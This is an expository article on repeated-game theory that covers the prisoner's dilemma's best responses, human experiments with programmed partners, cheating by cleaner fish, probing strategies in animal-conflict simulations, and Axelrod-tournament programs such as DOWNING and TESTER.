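# How learning agents tell exploitable opponents from retaliatory ones in repeated games

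## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and what pays against each kind of opponent

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice each round, and each can respond to what the other did before. A self-interested player often does best by exploiting a partner who tolerates it and cooperating with one who retaliates. How does a learning agent come to tell these partners apart, and what does it do once it can?

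Economists, biologists and computer scientists have mostly studied the question with one small game, the prisoner's dilemma. It is named after a story about two accomplices whom the police question separately. Each can stay silent or confess and betray the other. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor charge. Confessing may earn a lighter sentence, but the reduction is smaller if both confess. According to Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher invented the game in about 1950, and A. W. Tucker formalised it shortly afterwards.

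### The game and its payoffs

Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points; if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Axelrod used these payoffs throughout his book. Four decades later, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used the same payoffs in games between language models and the classic strategies.

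In a single round, defection is the better choice whatever the other player does. It earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who both reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3. The game's definition also requires mutual cooperation to score higher than the average of 5 and 0, so that players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other. Here, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points per round, while taking turns would average 2.5.

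Repetition changes the calculation because a defection now may alter what the partner does later. It helps cooperation only if nobody knows which round will be the last. In a known last round, defecting can't affect later play, so both players defect. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Theorists therefore usually let the game end at random. After each round, another follows with probability δ, the continuation probability. A point due one round from now is worth δ on average, and a point due two rounds from now is worth δ². A player who gets 1 point in every round can therefore expect a total of 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9, the total is 10 points, and the average game lasts ten rounds.

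Axelrod's version of δ also accounts for impatience, the lower value people put on later rewards, but the algebra is the same. Payne and Alloui-Cros gave their matches a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of ending after each round, so δ was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25, ignoring a 30-round cap that few matches reached.

In this setting, an agent exploits a partner by defecting while the partner keeps cooperating, which earns the agent more than mutual cooperation would and leaves the partner with less. An agent retaliates by making a partner worse off in response to being exploited. In Axelrod's version of the game, players can do either only by defecting, because they cannot make binding threats, see how the other player treats third parties, walk away, or change the other player's payoffs.

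### Five standard strategies

A strategy is a rule that determines a player's move after any history of play. An unconditional cooperator cooperates in every round, and an unconditional defector defects in every round. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. A player using grim trigger, which Axelrod calls "permanent retaliation", cooperates until the partner defects once and then defects forever. A win-stay, lose-shift player starts by cooperating, then repeats the last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a payoff of 1 or 0.

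Tit-for-tat and grim trigger players are conditional cooperators: they cooperate with cooperators and answer defection with defection. Win-stay, lose-shift is a looser relative. The differences come out against a partner who cooperates twice, defects twice and then cooperates again (C for cooperate, D for defect):

| Strategy | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
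| *The partner's moves* | C | C | D | D | C | C | |
| Unconditional cooperator | C | C | C | C | C | C | 22 |
| Unconditional defector | D | D | D | D | D | D | 2 |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | C | D | D | C | 15 |
| Grim trigger | C | C | C | D | D | D | 12 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | C | C | D | C | C | 18 |

Six rounds of mutual cooperation would have earned the partner 18 points. Compared with that total, the two defections gained 4 points against the unconditional cooperator, lost 3 against tit-for-tat and 6 against grim trigger, and made no difference against win-stay, lose-shift. Win-stay, lose-shift gets 0 in round 3 and switches to defection, then gets only 1 in round 4 and returns to cooperation in round 5. The four cooperative types make identical moves through round 3 because they differ only in how they respond to a defection.

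### The best response to each

A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against what the opponent is playing. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, also require it to stay optimal at every later point that play reaches. The best response to each of the simple strategies takes only a few lines to work out.

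Against an unconditional cooperator, each defection earns 5 instead of 3 and does not affect later rounds. Constant defection therefore earns 5/(1 − δ) and constant cooperation 3/(1 − δ), so defection is better for every δ. At δ = 0.9 the totals are 50 and 30, and constant defection reduces the cooperator's own total from 30 to 0.

An unconditional defector also makes the same move whatever happens, so again only the current round counts. Defecting earns 1 point and cooperating earns 0. Constant defection therefore earns 1/(1 − δ), or 10 points at δ = 0.9. A tit-for-tat player gets 9 because it cooperates in the first round.

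Tit-for-tat is harder to analyze because its next move depends on the player's current one. It depends on nothing earlier, so the player only ever faces two situations, an opponent about to cooperate or one about to defect. A sensible plan makes the same choice each time a situation recurs, which leaves three candidates. The player can always cooperate, always defect, or alternate between defecting and accepting a round of punishment to restore cooperation.

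- Cooperating throughout earns 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).
- Alternating, with defection first, earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − δ²). Over each pair of rounds the comparison is between 5 + 0 and 3 + 3δ, so cooperation does at least as well when δ ≥ 2/3.
- Defecting throughout earns 5 once and 1 ever after, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which gives δ ≥ 1/2.

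Against tit-for-tat at δ = 0.9, always cooperating earns 30 points, alternating between defection and cooperation earns 26.3, and always defecting earns 14. Cooperation is a best response only when δ is at least 2/3, because below that threshold alternating earns more.

Lerer and Peysakhovich say that the best response to a committed tit-for-tat player is always to cooperate, not to play tit-for-tat in return. The two responses earn the same unless someone defects by mistake. Suppose a player does so once against tit-for-tat, with δ = 0.9. Accepting the punishment and cooperating from then on earns the player 27 points, whereas playing tit-for-tat makes the two players alternate defections forever and earns 23.7.

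Grim trigger never cooperates again after the first defection, so a player who has defected once does best to keep defecting. Defecting from the first round earns 5 + δ/(1 − δ), the same as constant defection against tit-for-tat, and cooperation does at least as well when δ ≥ 1/2. Delaying the first defection shrinks the gain and the later loss by the same factor, so if defecting in round 1 does not raise the total payoff, neither does defecting in round 20. Grim trigger supports cooperation at lower values of δ than tit-for-tat does, because a defector can restore cooperation with tit-for-tat by cooperating for one round but cannot do so with grim trigger.

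At these payoffs, a constant defector can exploit a player who follows win-stay, lose-shift. The player alternates between cooperation and defection, so the defector collects 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. That averages 3 points a round, the same as mutual cooperation, but the 5 comes first, so constant defection is slightly better than cooperation at every δ below 1. At δ = 0.9, the defector earns 31.1 points, compared with 30 from mutual cooperation, while the win-stay, lose-shift player earns 4.7. The player retaliates every other round, but even a patient exploiter loses less from the retaliation than it gains from the exploitation.

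The totals at δ = 0.9 for the player who faces each opponent are as follows.

| Opponent | Always cooperate | Alternate, defecting first | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 30 | 40.5 | **50** |
| Unconditional defector | 0 | 5.3 | **10** |
| Tit-for-tat | **30** | 26.3 | 14 |
| Grim trigger | **30** | 9.3 | 14 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 30 | 23.3 | **31.1** |

A player can also forgive only some defections. Axelrod suggests returning "only nine-tenths of a tit for a tat" so that feuds die down, and Payne and Alloui-Cros include a player that forgives each defection with a probability of 10 percent. At δ = 0.9 this much leniency is safe, because alternating between defection and cooperation earns 27.7 points against such a player, less than the 30 from constant cooperation. Alternating becomes profitable once the probability of forgiveness exceeds 1 − 2/(3δ), or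 about 26 percent. By this measure, a player can be exploitable even if it punishes most defections.

### How much the future has to matter

Axelrod's first formal result is that no strategy is best against every opponent when δ is high enough. The proof is that a player does best against an unconditional defector only by defecting from the first round, and does best against grim trigger only by never defecting, so no opening move is best against both.

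When δ is below 1/4, the conflict disappears because constant defection is the best reply to all five strategies, and a player gains nothing by knowing which one it faces. Against tit-for-tat, alternation is the best reply for δ between 1/4 and 2/3. (Axelrod remarks that constant defection is worthwhile when δ is under 1/2. It does beat cooperation there, but alternation beats both until δ falls to 1/4. His worked example at δ = 0.3 gives 6.2 points for alternation, but the formula in his notes gives 5.5. The ranking is the same with either figure.) The shortest matches that Payne and Alloui-Cros ran had a 75 percent chance of ending after each round, which puts δ exactly at 1/4. At their middle setting, δ = 0.75, cooperation is the best of the three against tit-for-tat, with 12 points to 11.4 for alternation and 8 for constant defection.

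A partner can therefore become exploitable even if it is as willing to retaliate as before. Axelrod's example is a manufacturer on the edge of bankruptcy. Even its best customers begin to refuse payment, complaining of poor quality or late delivery. They no longer expect to need the firm again, so the threat of being cut off doesn't deter them.

### What a payoff maximiser does

A player who knows the opponent's rule and wants only to maximise its own total should exploit an unconditional cooperator at any δ. It should cooperate with tit-for-tat and grim trigger when δ is at least 2/3. Axelrod concludes that unconditional cooperation gives other players an incentive to exploit it. He adds that this also harms bystanders, who later meet an exploiter that has not learned to stop.

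In Axelrod's set-up, the payoffs already include whatever concern each player has for the other, so a kind player and a selfish one who see the same points on a screen may be playing different games. Suppose a player values each point its partner gets at a fraction *a* of one of its own. Exploiting an unconditional cooperator is then worth 5 a round, and mutual cooperation is worth 3 + 3*a*. If *a* exceeds 2/3, the player does better by cooperating, even with a partner who would never retaliate. The derivations give the best course for a player who cares only about its own points, but they don't show whether any given person or program is such a player.

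These calculations also assume that the game goes on regardless of how badly the partner is doing. Axelrod notes that an unsuccessful player may be more likely to die, go bankrupt or look for another partner, so exploiting someone who cannot retaliate might be a mistake. A small rise in the chance of the game ending is enough to make it one. If both players cooperate for 3 points a round and the game has a 10 percent chance of ending after each round, it lasts 10 rounds on average and is worth 30 points. Constant exploitation earns 5 points a round, but if it raises the chance of ending to one in six, the game lasts 6 rounds on average and is also worth 30. If the chance rises any further, exploitation is worth less than cooperation.

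Every calculation above assumes the player already knows the opponent's rule. One of the programs in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments has to infer it from past moves. It estimates whether it faces tit-for-tat, grim trigger, an unconditional cooperator or an unconditional defector, then plays the best response to the most likely one. A mistaken estimate can lose many points, since constant defection earns 50 points against an unconditional cooperator but only 14 against a grim trigger player.

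## Experiments with people and animals on who gets exploited

Around 1960, psychologists began testing the implications of the payoff tables on people by secretly programming the partner. Each participant sat alone and believed that another person was choosing in a nearby room, but was playing against a fixed rule. Because the rule never varied, any difference in how people treated an unconditional cooperator and a tit-for-tat player had to come from how they interpreted the partner's moves.

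### Programmed partners

In Solomon's 1960 experiment on interpersonal trust, an accomplice of the experimenter always cooperated, always defected, or matched the participant's behaviour. Keiffer and Deutsch, in *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation*, report that matching drew the most cooperation and the warmest attitudes towards the accomplice, while neither fixed rule drew much cooperation. *Suckers or Saviors?*, by Weber and Murnighan (2008), reports that Solomon's participants exploited the accomplice who always cooperated, whom they found puzzling. It also summarises a 1965 experiment by Lave in which unconditional cooperation worked at first, but participants who realised that nothing would provoke this "Gandhi strategy" tended to switch to constant defection. Keiffer and Deutsch cite other studies with the same pattern, including *The effectiveness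 of pacifist strategies in bargaining games* (1965), by Shure, Meeker and Hansford. Keiffer and Deutsch say the people who exploit a pacifist are those who are out for themselves or out to win, a condition that later retellings often drop.

Keiffer and Deutsch's technical report on their own experiment, written for the US Office of Naval Research, is detailed enough to show what individual people did. They recruited 192 people aged 18 to 55 from a teachers' college and the actors' union in New York. Mutual cooperation paid each player 10 cents a round, and mutual defection cost each 10 cents. A lone defector won 20 cents and the cooperator lost 20. Participants played four series of 30 rounds, supposedly with a new person each time, though three of the four partners were programs. Playing against the constant defector soured people so much that it distorted the next series, so Keiffer and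 Deutsch analysed only each person's first series. That left only six people for each partner in the ordinary two-person game.

| Partner | Rounds 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26–30 | Cooperative choices out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 17.2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.3 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 21.7 |
| Unconditional defector | 2.2 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 8.0 |

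People learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat and to stop cooperating with the defector. Their average cooperation with the unconditional cooperator didn't change, but individuals varied widely, from one who cooperated once in 30 rounds to one who cooperated every time. Against tit-for-tat, five of the six participants cooperated at least 19 times. Keiffer and Deutsch attribute the difference to how much participants can learn from each partner's moves. An unconditional cooperator rewards whatever the participant starts with, which gives the participant little information and no reason to change. Tit-for-tat is more informative because it rewards cooperation and punishes everything else.

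Participants also exploited the unconditional cooperator far less than they could have. Constant defection would have earned them $6.00 over the 30 rounds, and constant cooperation $3.00. At the average rate of cooperation, they made about $4.28.

Keiffer and Deutsch had people write down before each round what they expected the partner to do, which separates recognising a cooperator from choosing whether to exploit it better than most of these experiments do. Across the different versions of the game, participants expected cooperation most often from the unconditional cooperator and least often from the defector. They were also more likely to defect while expecting cooperation when the partner was the unconditional cooperator than when it was tit-for-tat, so many acted on their different expectations. But expecting a partner to cooperate next round is a weaker belief than expecting it to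 cooperate after being betrayed, and someone who never defects has no evidence about how the partner responds to betrayal.

One of Keiffer and Deutsch's results is hard to reconcile with any simple rule that people exploit harmless opponents. They also presented the same game in "decomposed" form, as a list of what each choice gives the chooser and the other player. In the first version, cooperating gave the chooser nothing and the other player 10 cents, while defecting gave the chooser 10 cents and cost the other player 20. In the second, cooperating gave the chooser 10 cents and the other player nothing, while defecting gave the chooser 20 cents and cost the other player 30. The two versions produce identical payoffs once both players' choices are added up. Yet people facing an unconditional cooperator cooperated 5.7 times out of 30 in the first version and 26.2 times in the second. In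 the second version, they cooperated only 13.5 times with tit-for-tat, reversing the usual ranking. Keiffer and Deutsch suspect that taking 20 cents while costing someone 30 looked too greedy, and that tit-for-tat's retaliation then made greed seem normal, but they admit that they have no data to support this.

Pool and Grofman's *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* reports a finer test from West Germany. They found almost nothing in Oskamp's long 1971 review of work with programmed partners about partners who retaliate only some of the time. They had 41 people aged 15 to 21 play three games of 100 rounds each against a computer, and told them it was one. The computer copied the participant's last move with a probability *p* of either 5/8 or 7/8 and otherwise did the opposite. Participants earned 5 pfennigs when both sides cooperated, nothing when both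 defected, and 8 when only they defected, and they lost 3 when only they cooperated.

Against such a partner, a player who always cooperates earns an average of 5*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 3, pfennigs per round, and one who always defects earns 8(1 − *p*). The two strategies earn the same when *p* = 11/16. When *p* = 7/8, cooperating earns 4 pfennigs per round and defecting earns 1. When *p* = 5/8, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2, so this partner is worth exploiting.

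Outside the opening and closing rounds, participants cooperated 49 percent of the time with the more faithful copier and 30 percent with the less faithful one. Thirty-five of the 41 people cooperated more with the more faithful copier. When the computer's rule changed between the first game and the second, most people's behaviour moved in the right direction, which suggests that they were responding to the partner rather than following a habit. But they responded weakly, and still defected about half the time against the more faithful copier, which made cooperation worth three extra pfennigs a round. In this experiment, people mistook a retaliator for an exploitable partner more often than the reverse.

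Pool and Grofman also gave some participants a hint, supposedly from a spy in the computer room, that the computer's moves might depend on theirs. The hint raised cooperation with both partners, from 43 to 55 percent where cooperating was the better choice and from 25 to 37 percent where it wasn't. It made people more cautious but no better at working out whether the partner's reactions were strong enough to matter. Pool and Grofman also conclude that a partner who credibly commits to copying the other player's moves just often enough can get more cooperation than it gives. The extortion strategies of later decades took this idea much further.

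### Which players exploit

People's varied responses to the same unconditional cooperator suggest that they wanted different things from the game. Kuhlman and Marshello (1975) tested this possibility in *Individual differences in game motivation as moderators of preprogrammed strategy effects in prisoner's dilemma*. They first sorted participants by how they divided points with another person in simple choices. Cooperative players preferred a high total for both people, individualistic players a high score for themselves, and competitive players the widest lead over the other person. Each participant then played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a partner who always cooperated, played tit-for-tat or always defected.

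The usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 can show how a player with each of the three motives should play when the game is likely to continue.

| Player's aim | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against tit-for-tat | Against an unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest joint total | Cooperate (6 a round, not 5) | Cooperate (6 a round) | Cooperate (5 a round, not 2) |
| Highest own score | Defect (5, not 3) | Cooperate | Defect (1, not 0) |
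| Largest lead | Defect (lead of 5, not 0) | Defect (lead of 5 once, then 0) | Defect (0, not 5 behind) |

The behavior of Kuhlman and Marshello's participants matched the table's predictions in eight of the nine cases. Individualists cooperated with tit-for-tat and defected against both the constant defector and the unconditional cooperator. Competitors defected against all three. Cooperative players cooperated with tit-for-tat and the unconditional cooperator. The exception was that they defected against the constant defector, whereas players concerned only with the joint total would have kept cooperating. They were evidently willing to cooperate only if the other person did not take advantage of them.

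Only the individualists treated the harmless partner and the retaliatory one differently, but this doesn't show that the other players couldn't tell them apart. Competitors have the same best move against all three partners, so they would treat them identically even if they knew exactly what each would do. Cooperative players had no wish to defect on the harmless partner or the retaliatory one, so they may never have found out which would hit back. A test of whether players can identify an exploitable partner therefore has to use players who would gain from knowing, and here only the individualists would.

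They are also the players described by the theory in the previous section, and their behaviour agrees with its calculations. How a harmless partner fares in the population as a whole depends on the mix of motives, and an average over everybody, like the 17.2 in New York, hides the difference between players who exploit constantly and players who never do.

Van Lange and Visser (1999), in *Locomotion in Social Dilemmas*, tested the same three motives against the same three partners and again found that competitors cooperated less than the rest. They also let players change how much their results depended on each other, which the standard game does not allow. When a partner never cooperated, people cooperated less and reduced their dependence on that partner.

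### One consistent contributor in a group

Weber and Murnighan thought that the experiments on pairs had given unconditional cooperators an undeserved reputation as suckers. They had groups of four play a public goods game, in which each person chooses whether to put money into a common pool that pays out to everybody. In three of their four studies, each player began every round with 60 cents, or the equivalent in points, and could keep it or contribute it. Each contribution paid every member 40 cents, including the contributor. Contributing therefore cost a player 20 cents net whatever the others did, but each player got $1.60 if all four contributed and 60 cents if nobody did. Weber and Murnighan called someone who contributed in every round a "consistent contributor".

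The payoffs favor a persistent contributor more than they do in a pair. The contributor gives up 20 cents a round but gains 40 cents each time its example leads someone else to contribute. It breaks even if its persistence produces one extra contribution every two rounds from any of the other three people. A free rider also cannot single out the contributor, because withholding money hurts all the other members equally, including people who might then stop contributing themselves.

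Weber and Murnighan put more weight on psychology. Tit-for-tat gives a clear answer to a clear provocation between two players, but in a group it's uncertain whom to copy, and retaliating against one free rider also hurts the people who contributed, who may retaliate in turn. Someone who contributes every time sends a clear signal. They propose that this reassures members who are willing to cooperate but afraid of being the only one, and shifts the group's sense of what is normal.

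Keiffer and Deutsch had earlier found no significant difference between a three-person prisoner's dilemma and the two-person game. When the program cooperated unconditionally, people cooperated 16 times out of 30 in the three-person game, compared with 17 in the two-person game. But participants in the unconditional series faced programs, so the cooperator had no undecided third person to win over. If Weber and Murnighan are right, the number of players matters less than whether some of them can be persuaded.

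Their first two studies reanalysed other researchers' data. The first data set covered 35 six-round games among Dutch participants, mostly economics students. Nine groups included at least one consistent contributor, and the other members of those groups contributed an average of 1.96 times in the last four rounds, compared with 1.34 in the remaining groups. Consistent contributors earned $7.45 on average, their fellow members $8.08, and people in groups without a consistent contributor $5.93. Consistent contributors were therefore exploited, in the sense that their fellow members did better at their expense, but they still earned more than people in groups without one. The second data set, from 108 students playing ten rounds over a month, showed a similar pattern. Consistent contributors were also more common in it when contributing cost less, making up 32.5 percent of players when each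 unit returned 0.75 to every member and 8.8 percent when it returned 0.30.

These comparisons don't prove that consistent contributors make their groups more cooperative. A conditional cooperator whose companions all contribute will also contribute every round and be counted as a consistent contributor, so the group's cooperation may have produced the contributor. Weber and Murnighan accept that the archival studies can't establish causes, and in the next two studies they planted an accomplice who contributed in all 20 rounds.

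In the third study, with 48 students, the other group members contributed an average of 9.5 times in the last 16 rounds with the accomplice present and 6.95 times without. The gap was widest near the end, where theory expects cooperation to collapse. In the last five rounds, they contributed 65 percent of the time with the accomplice and 36 percent without. Payoffs were slightly but not significantly higher in the accomplice's groups. The comparison excludes one control group because one of its members spontaneously contributed in each of the first 18 rounds. His three companions contributed an average of 15.7 times out of 16, which illustrates the theory, but excluding them made the controls look less cooperative. Including them raises the control average to about 8.1 and cuts the difference from roughly 2.6 contributions to 1.4.

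The fourth study has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Its main result is that members of groups with a consistent contributor contributed almost three times as often as members of other groups, 11 times out of 16 rather than 4. But consistent contributors also emerged unplanned in five of the nine control groups, and Weber and Murnighan counted those five as groups with a consistent contributor. This left as controls only the four groups in which nobody had cooperated throughout. Recombining all nine control groups from the published averages gives between 8 and 9 contributions per person, compared with about 11 in groups with an accomplice. One unconditional cooperator therefore had a respectable effect, but one much smaller than a tripling.

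This study also varied who the accomplice was supposed to be. Groups contributed 12.3 times when they believed the contributor was a doctoral student and 9.7 times when they believed she was a part-time secretary. Everybody in the secretary's groups ranked her as the least influential member. They also rated her as less rational than the doctoral student, who had made the same moves. Her companions still contributed more than people in the four remaining control groups. The evidence on why a consistent contributor leads others to contribute more is weaker. Participants with a consistent contributor reported stronger cooperative norms in the fourth study but not reliably in the third, and they answered the questions after playing, so their own behaviour could have influenced their answers.

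Players' motives did not change the contributor's effect in either experiment, though they determined nearly all of the results in Kuhlman and Marshello's pairs. Each study had only a few dozen people, so a moderate difference between prosocial and selfish players could easily have gone undetected. Still, none of the four studies found anything like Lave's pattern, in which people learn that a cooperator won't retaliate and then start exploiting it.

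The direction of the classic result is thus well supported, but its size is less certain. The result holds when a player faces one partner and wants either personal gain or a higher score than the partner, and merely changing how the payoffs are displayed can weaken or even reverse it. It should not be applied to groups in which some members would cooperate if given a reason.

### Cleaner fish and their clients

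Outside the laboratory, potential victims seldom have identical means of defence. In a series of studies from 2002 onwards, the biologists Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter used this natural variation to study cheating by a reef fish, the bluestreak cleaner wrasse. Cleaners occupy fixed stations where other fish, their clients, come to have parasites removed. Cleaners prefer the client's protective mucus to parasites, and eating it counts as cheating. A bitten client often jolts visibly, so an observer can estimate how often cleaners cheat.

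Most clients cannot cheat in return, so this game differs from the prisoner's dilemma. Their options depend on the species. A predatory client can eat the cleaner. A resident client, whose home range contains only one cleaning station, chases a cleaner that bites it. A visiting client can reach several stations and leaves for another.

Cleaners cheat predators less than harmless clients. They serve visitors before residents because visitors can leave, while residents have nowhere else to go. They also behave better when a visitor is watching than when a resident is. How often they cheat a client depends more on its means of controlling them, such as the threat a predator poses, than on whether it can go elsewhere.

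Johnstone and Bshary (2002), in *From parasitism to mutualism*, argue that cooperation can survive when only one side is able to cheat, as long as the vulnerable side has some control over its partner. The clients have such control. Even a resident with no alternative station can chase the cleaner, so none of them is a true unconditional cooperator. The evidence from these fish therefore doesn't show how a cleaner would treat a client with no defence, but cleaners do cheat more where the sanction is milder, which is the direction the theory predicts.

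Whether a cleaner learns this or inherits the right habits probably depends on the client. Chasing can deter a cleaner only if it meets the same client again and remembers, and cleaners do build up relationships with residents before normal cleaning begins. In experiments that Bshary and Grutter published in 2005, plastic plates carrying two kinds of food stood in for clients. When a cleaner took the food it preferred, the experimenters either withdrew the plate or chased the fish with it. Cleaners came to eat more of the food they liked less, which they must have learned to do, since evolution cannot have prepared them for plastic plates. With predators, a cleaner that provokes a bite may not survive to learn from it, so restraint is more likely to rest on inherited caution, or on cues such as size and shape, than on each cleaner's own trial and error.

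## Strategies that test for retaliation, 1973 to 1993

Many animals can test an opponent by escalating a little and watching the response, at less risk than a cleaner fish would run by testing a predator. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, simulated a strategy that does this to help explain why animals of the same species seldom fight to the death. Male snakes of many species, for example, wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer don't attack an opponent that has turned away. Biologists usually explained such restraint by its benefit to the species, but Maynard Smith and Price asked whether it could benefit the individual.

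### The prober-retaliator

In the simulation, two animals take turns to move. Each can use a conventional tactic such as wrestling, use a dangerous one such as biting, or retreat and lose the contest. Every dangerous move has a 10 percent chance of seriously injuring the opponent, which must then retreat. An animal gains 60 points for winning, and loses 100 for suffering a serious injury and 2 for a scratch. Uninjured animals also gain up to 20 points for the time they save in a short contest. The animals remember nothing from earlier contests.

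Maynard Smith and Price programmed five strategies:

- Mouse never uses dangerous tactics and retreats as soon as the opponent does.
- Hawk always uses dangerous tactics.
- Bully attacks an opponent that fights conventionally, answers a first dangerous attack with conventional tactics, and retreats from a second.
- Retaliator fights conventionally and answers danger with danger.
- Prober-retaliator behaves like Retaliator, except that it has a 5 percent chance of making an unprovoked dangerous move at the start and after each conventional move by the opponent. If the opponent hits back, it returns to conventional tactics. If the opponent doesn't, it keeps attacking.

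They ran 2,000 contests for each pairing. Each column below gives one strategy's average payoff against the opponents listed on the left.

| Opponent | Mouse's payoff | Hawk's | Bully's | Retaliator's | Prober-retaliator's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 29.0 | 56.7 |
| Hawk | 19.5 | −19.5 | 4.9 | −22.3 | −20.1 |
| Bully | 19.5 | 74.6 | 41.5 | 57.1 | 59.4 |
| Retaliator | 29.0 | −18.1 | 11.9 | 29.0 | 26.9 |
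| Prober-retaliator | 17.2 | −18.9 | 11.2 | 23.1 | 21.9 |

Restraint benefits the individual, since in a population of Hawks, a Hawk loses 19.5 points per contest while a Mouse gains 19.5. Probing is also worth it if there are enough Mice. A prober-retaliator scores 27.7 points more against a Mouse than a plain retaliator does, and 2.1 points less against a retaliator. If a fraction *m* of the population are Mice and the rest are retaliators, probing is advantageous when 27.7*m* is greater than 2.1(1 − *m*), or when *m* exceeds 7 percent, the threshold Maynard Smith and Price give. They expected real populations to contain some Mice regardless of what natural selection favoured, because young, old, sick and injured animals would behave like them.

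Mice can also become more common without being weak. Maynard Smith and Price call Retaliator evolutionarily stable, meaning that no rare alternative does better once most of the population uses it. But Mice and retaliators never provoke each other to escalate, so each earns 29.0 points against either type. The stricter definition later in the same article does not count such a tie as stable. Chance alone could therefore raise the number of Mice until probing became profitable.

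Real animals can do better than probe at random. Maynard Smith and Price suggest that conventional fighting reveals an opponent's strength, so an animal would be more likely to probe an opponent that was already doing badly.

In later work on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, "Prober" refers to several rules, some of which open with a fixed series of moves instead of probing at random. Other names are also ambiguous. *Source code for axelrod.strategies.titfortat*, from the open-source Axelrod library of strategies, uses "Bully" for a player who does the opposite of tit-for-tat and never retreats. It also contains two different rules called "Gradual".

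### DOWNING

Axelrod's computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma included strategies that tested their opponents. For the first tournament, he invited game theorists to submit programs and received fourteen. Each played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself, and RANDOM, which chose each move by chance. Two programs that cooperated throughout a game scored 600 points each. Tit-for-tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won with an average of 504 points per game.

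DOWNING, by Leslie Downing, came tenth with 391 points. It built an opponent model from two probabilities: that the opponent cooperates after DOWNING cooperates (*c*), and that the opponent cooperates after DOWNING defects (*d*). The program worked like this:

1. It set both *c* and *d* to 0.5, which led it to defect in the first two rounds.
2. It updated the estimates after each round and gave its starting guess no weight once it had evidence.
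3. It chose the move with the best long-term payoff if the estimates were right. Under this model, constant cooperation earns 3*c* points a round, constant defection earns 1 + 4*d*, and alternating between the two earns (1 + 4*c* + 3*d*)/2.

If *c* and *d* are equal, the opponent isn't responding to DOWNING's moves and constant defection is best. If *c* is 1 and *d* is 0, as they are for tit-for-tat, cooperation is best.

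| Match | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Points after 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOWNING | D | D | D | D | D | D | 1,000 |
| Unconditional cooperator | C | C | C | C | C | C | 0 |
| | | | | | | | |
| DOWNING | D | D | C | C | C | C | 597 |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | D | C | C | C | 597 |

DOWNING keeps defecting against the unconditional cooperator because *d* rises to 1. When it plays tit-for-tat, *d* falls to 0, so it cooperates in round 3. Tit-for-tat defects in that round in response to DOWNING's defection in round 2, but both players cooperate from round 4 onwards. The resulting 597 points match the score Axelrod reports for this pairing.

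Few opponents recovered from DOWNING's opening as well as tit-for-tat did. Axelrod calls a program "nice" if it never defects first, and the top eight programs were all nice, ignoring the last couple of moves. DOWNING scored close to 600 points against only two of them and between 202 and 398 against the other six. Its lowest score was against FRIEDMAN, which played grim trigger. DOWNING earned 202 points and FRIEDMAN 207, which implies that DOWNING cooperated twice, earned no points either time, and defected for the rest of the game. Its highest score among the six was against NYDEGGER, which it exploited by 398 points to 158, but it would have earned about 200 points more by cooperating.

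DOWNING also scored only 202 points against its own copy. After two rounds of mutual defection, both programs cooperated at the same time. Each then counted the other's cooperation as a response to its own earlier defection. This made defection appear unpunished, so both programs defected for the rest of the game.

DOWNING's main flaw was its pessimistic starting guess. Axelrod found that it would have averaged 542 points and won the tournament if it had initially assumed that opponents were responsive.

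### TESTER and TRANQUILIZER

The second tournament had 62 entries plus RANDOM, and the contestants had read Axelrod's analysis of the first. Games ended at random and averaged 151 rounds, so constant mutual cooperation earned each player an average of 453 points. Tit-for-tat won again, with an average of 435.

TESTER, by David Gladstein, came 46th with 391 points. It defected in round 1 to test the opponent's response. If the opponent ever defected, TESTER "apologised" by cooperating and then played tit-for-tat for the rest of the game. Otherwise, it cooperated in rounds 2 and 3 and defected in every other round after that.

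| Match | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Average points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TESTER | D | C | C | D | C | D | C | 603 |
| Unconditional cooperator | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | 227 |
| | | | | | | | | |
| TESTER | D | C | C | C | C | C | C | 452 |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | C | C | C | C | 452 |

TESTER loses only one point by testing tit-for-tat. Five entries scored 227 points against TESTER, the same as an unconditional cooperator would have scored. One of them was tit-for-two-tats, submitted by John Maynard Smith. It defects only after two defections in a row, and TESTER never defects twice in a row, so tit-for-two-tats never defected against it.

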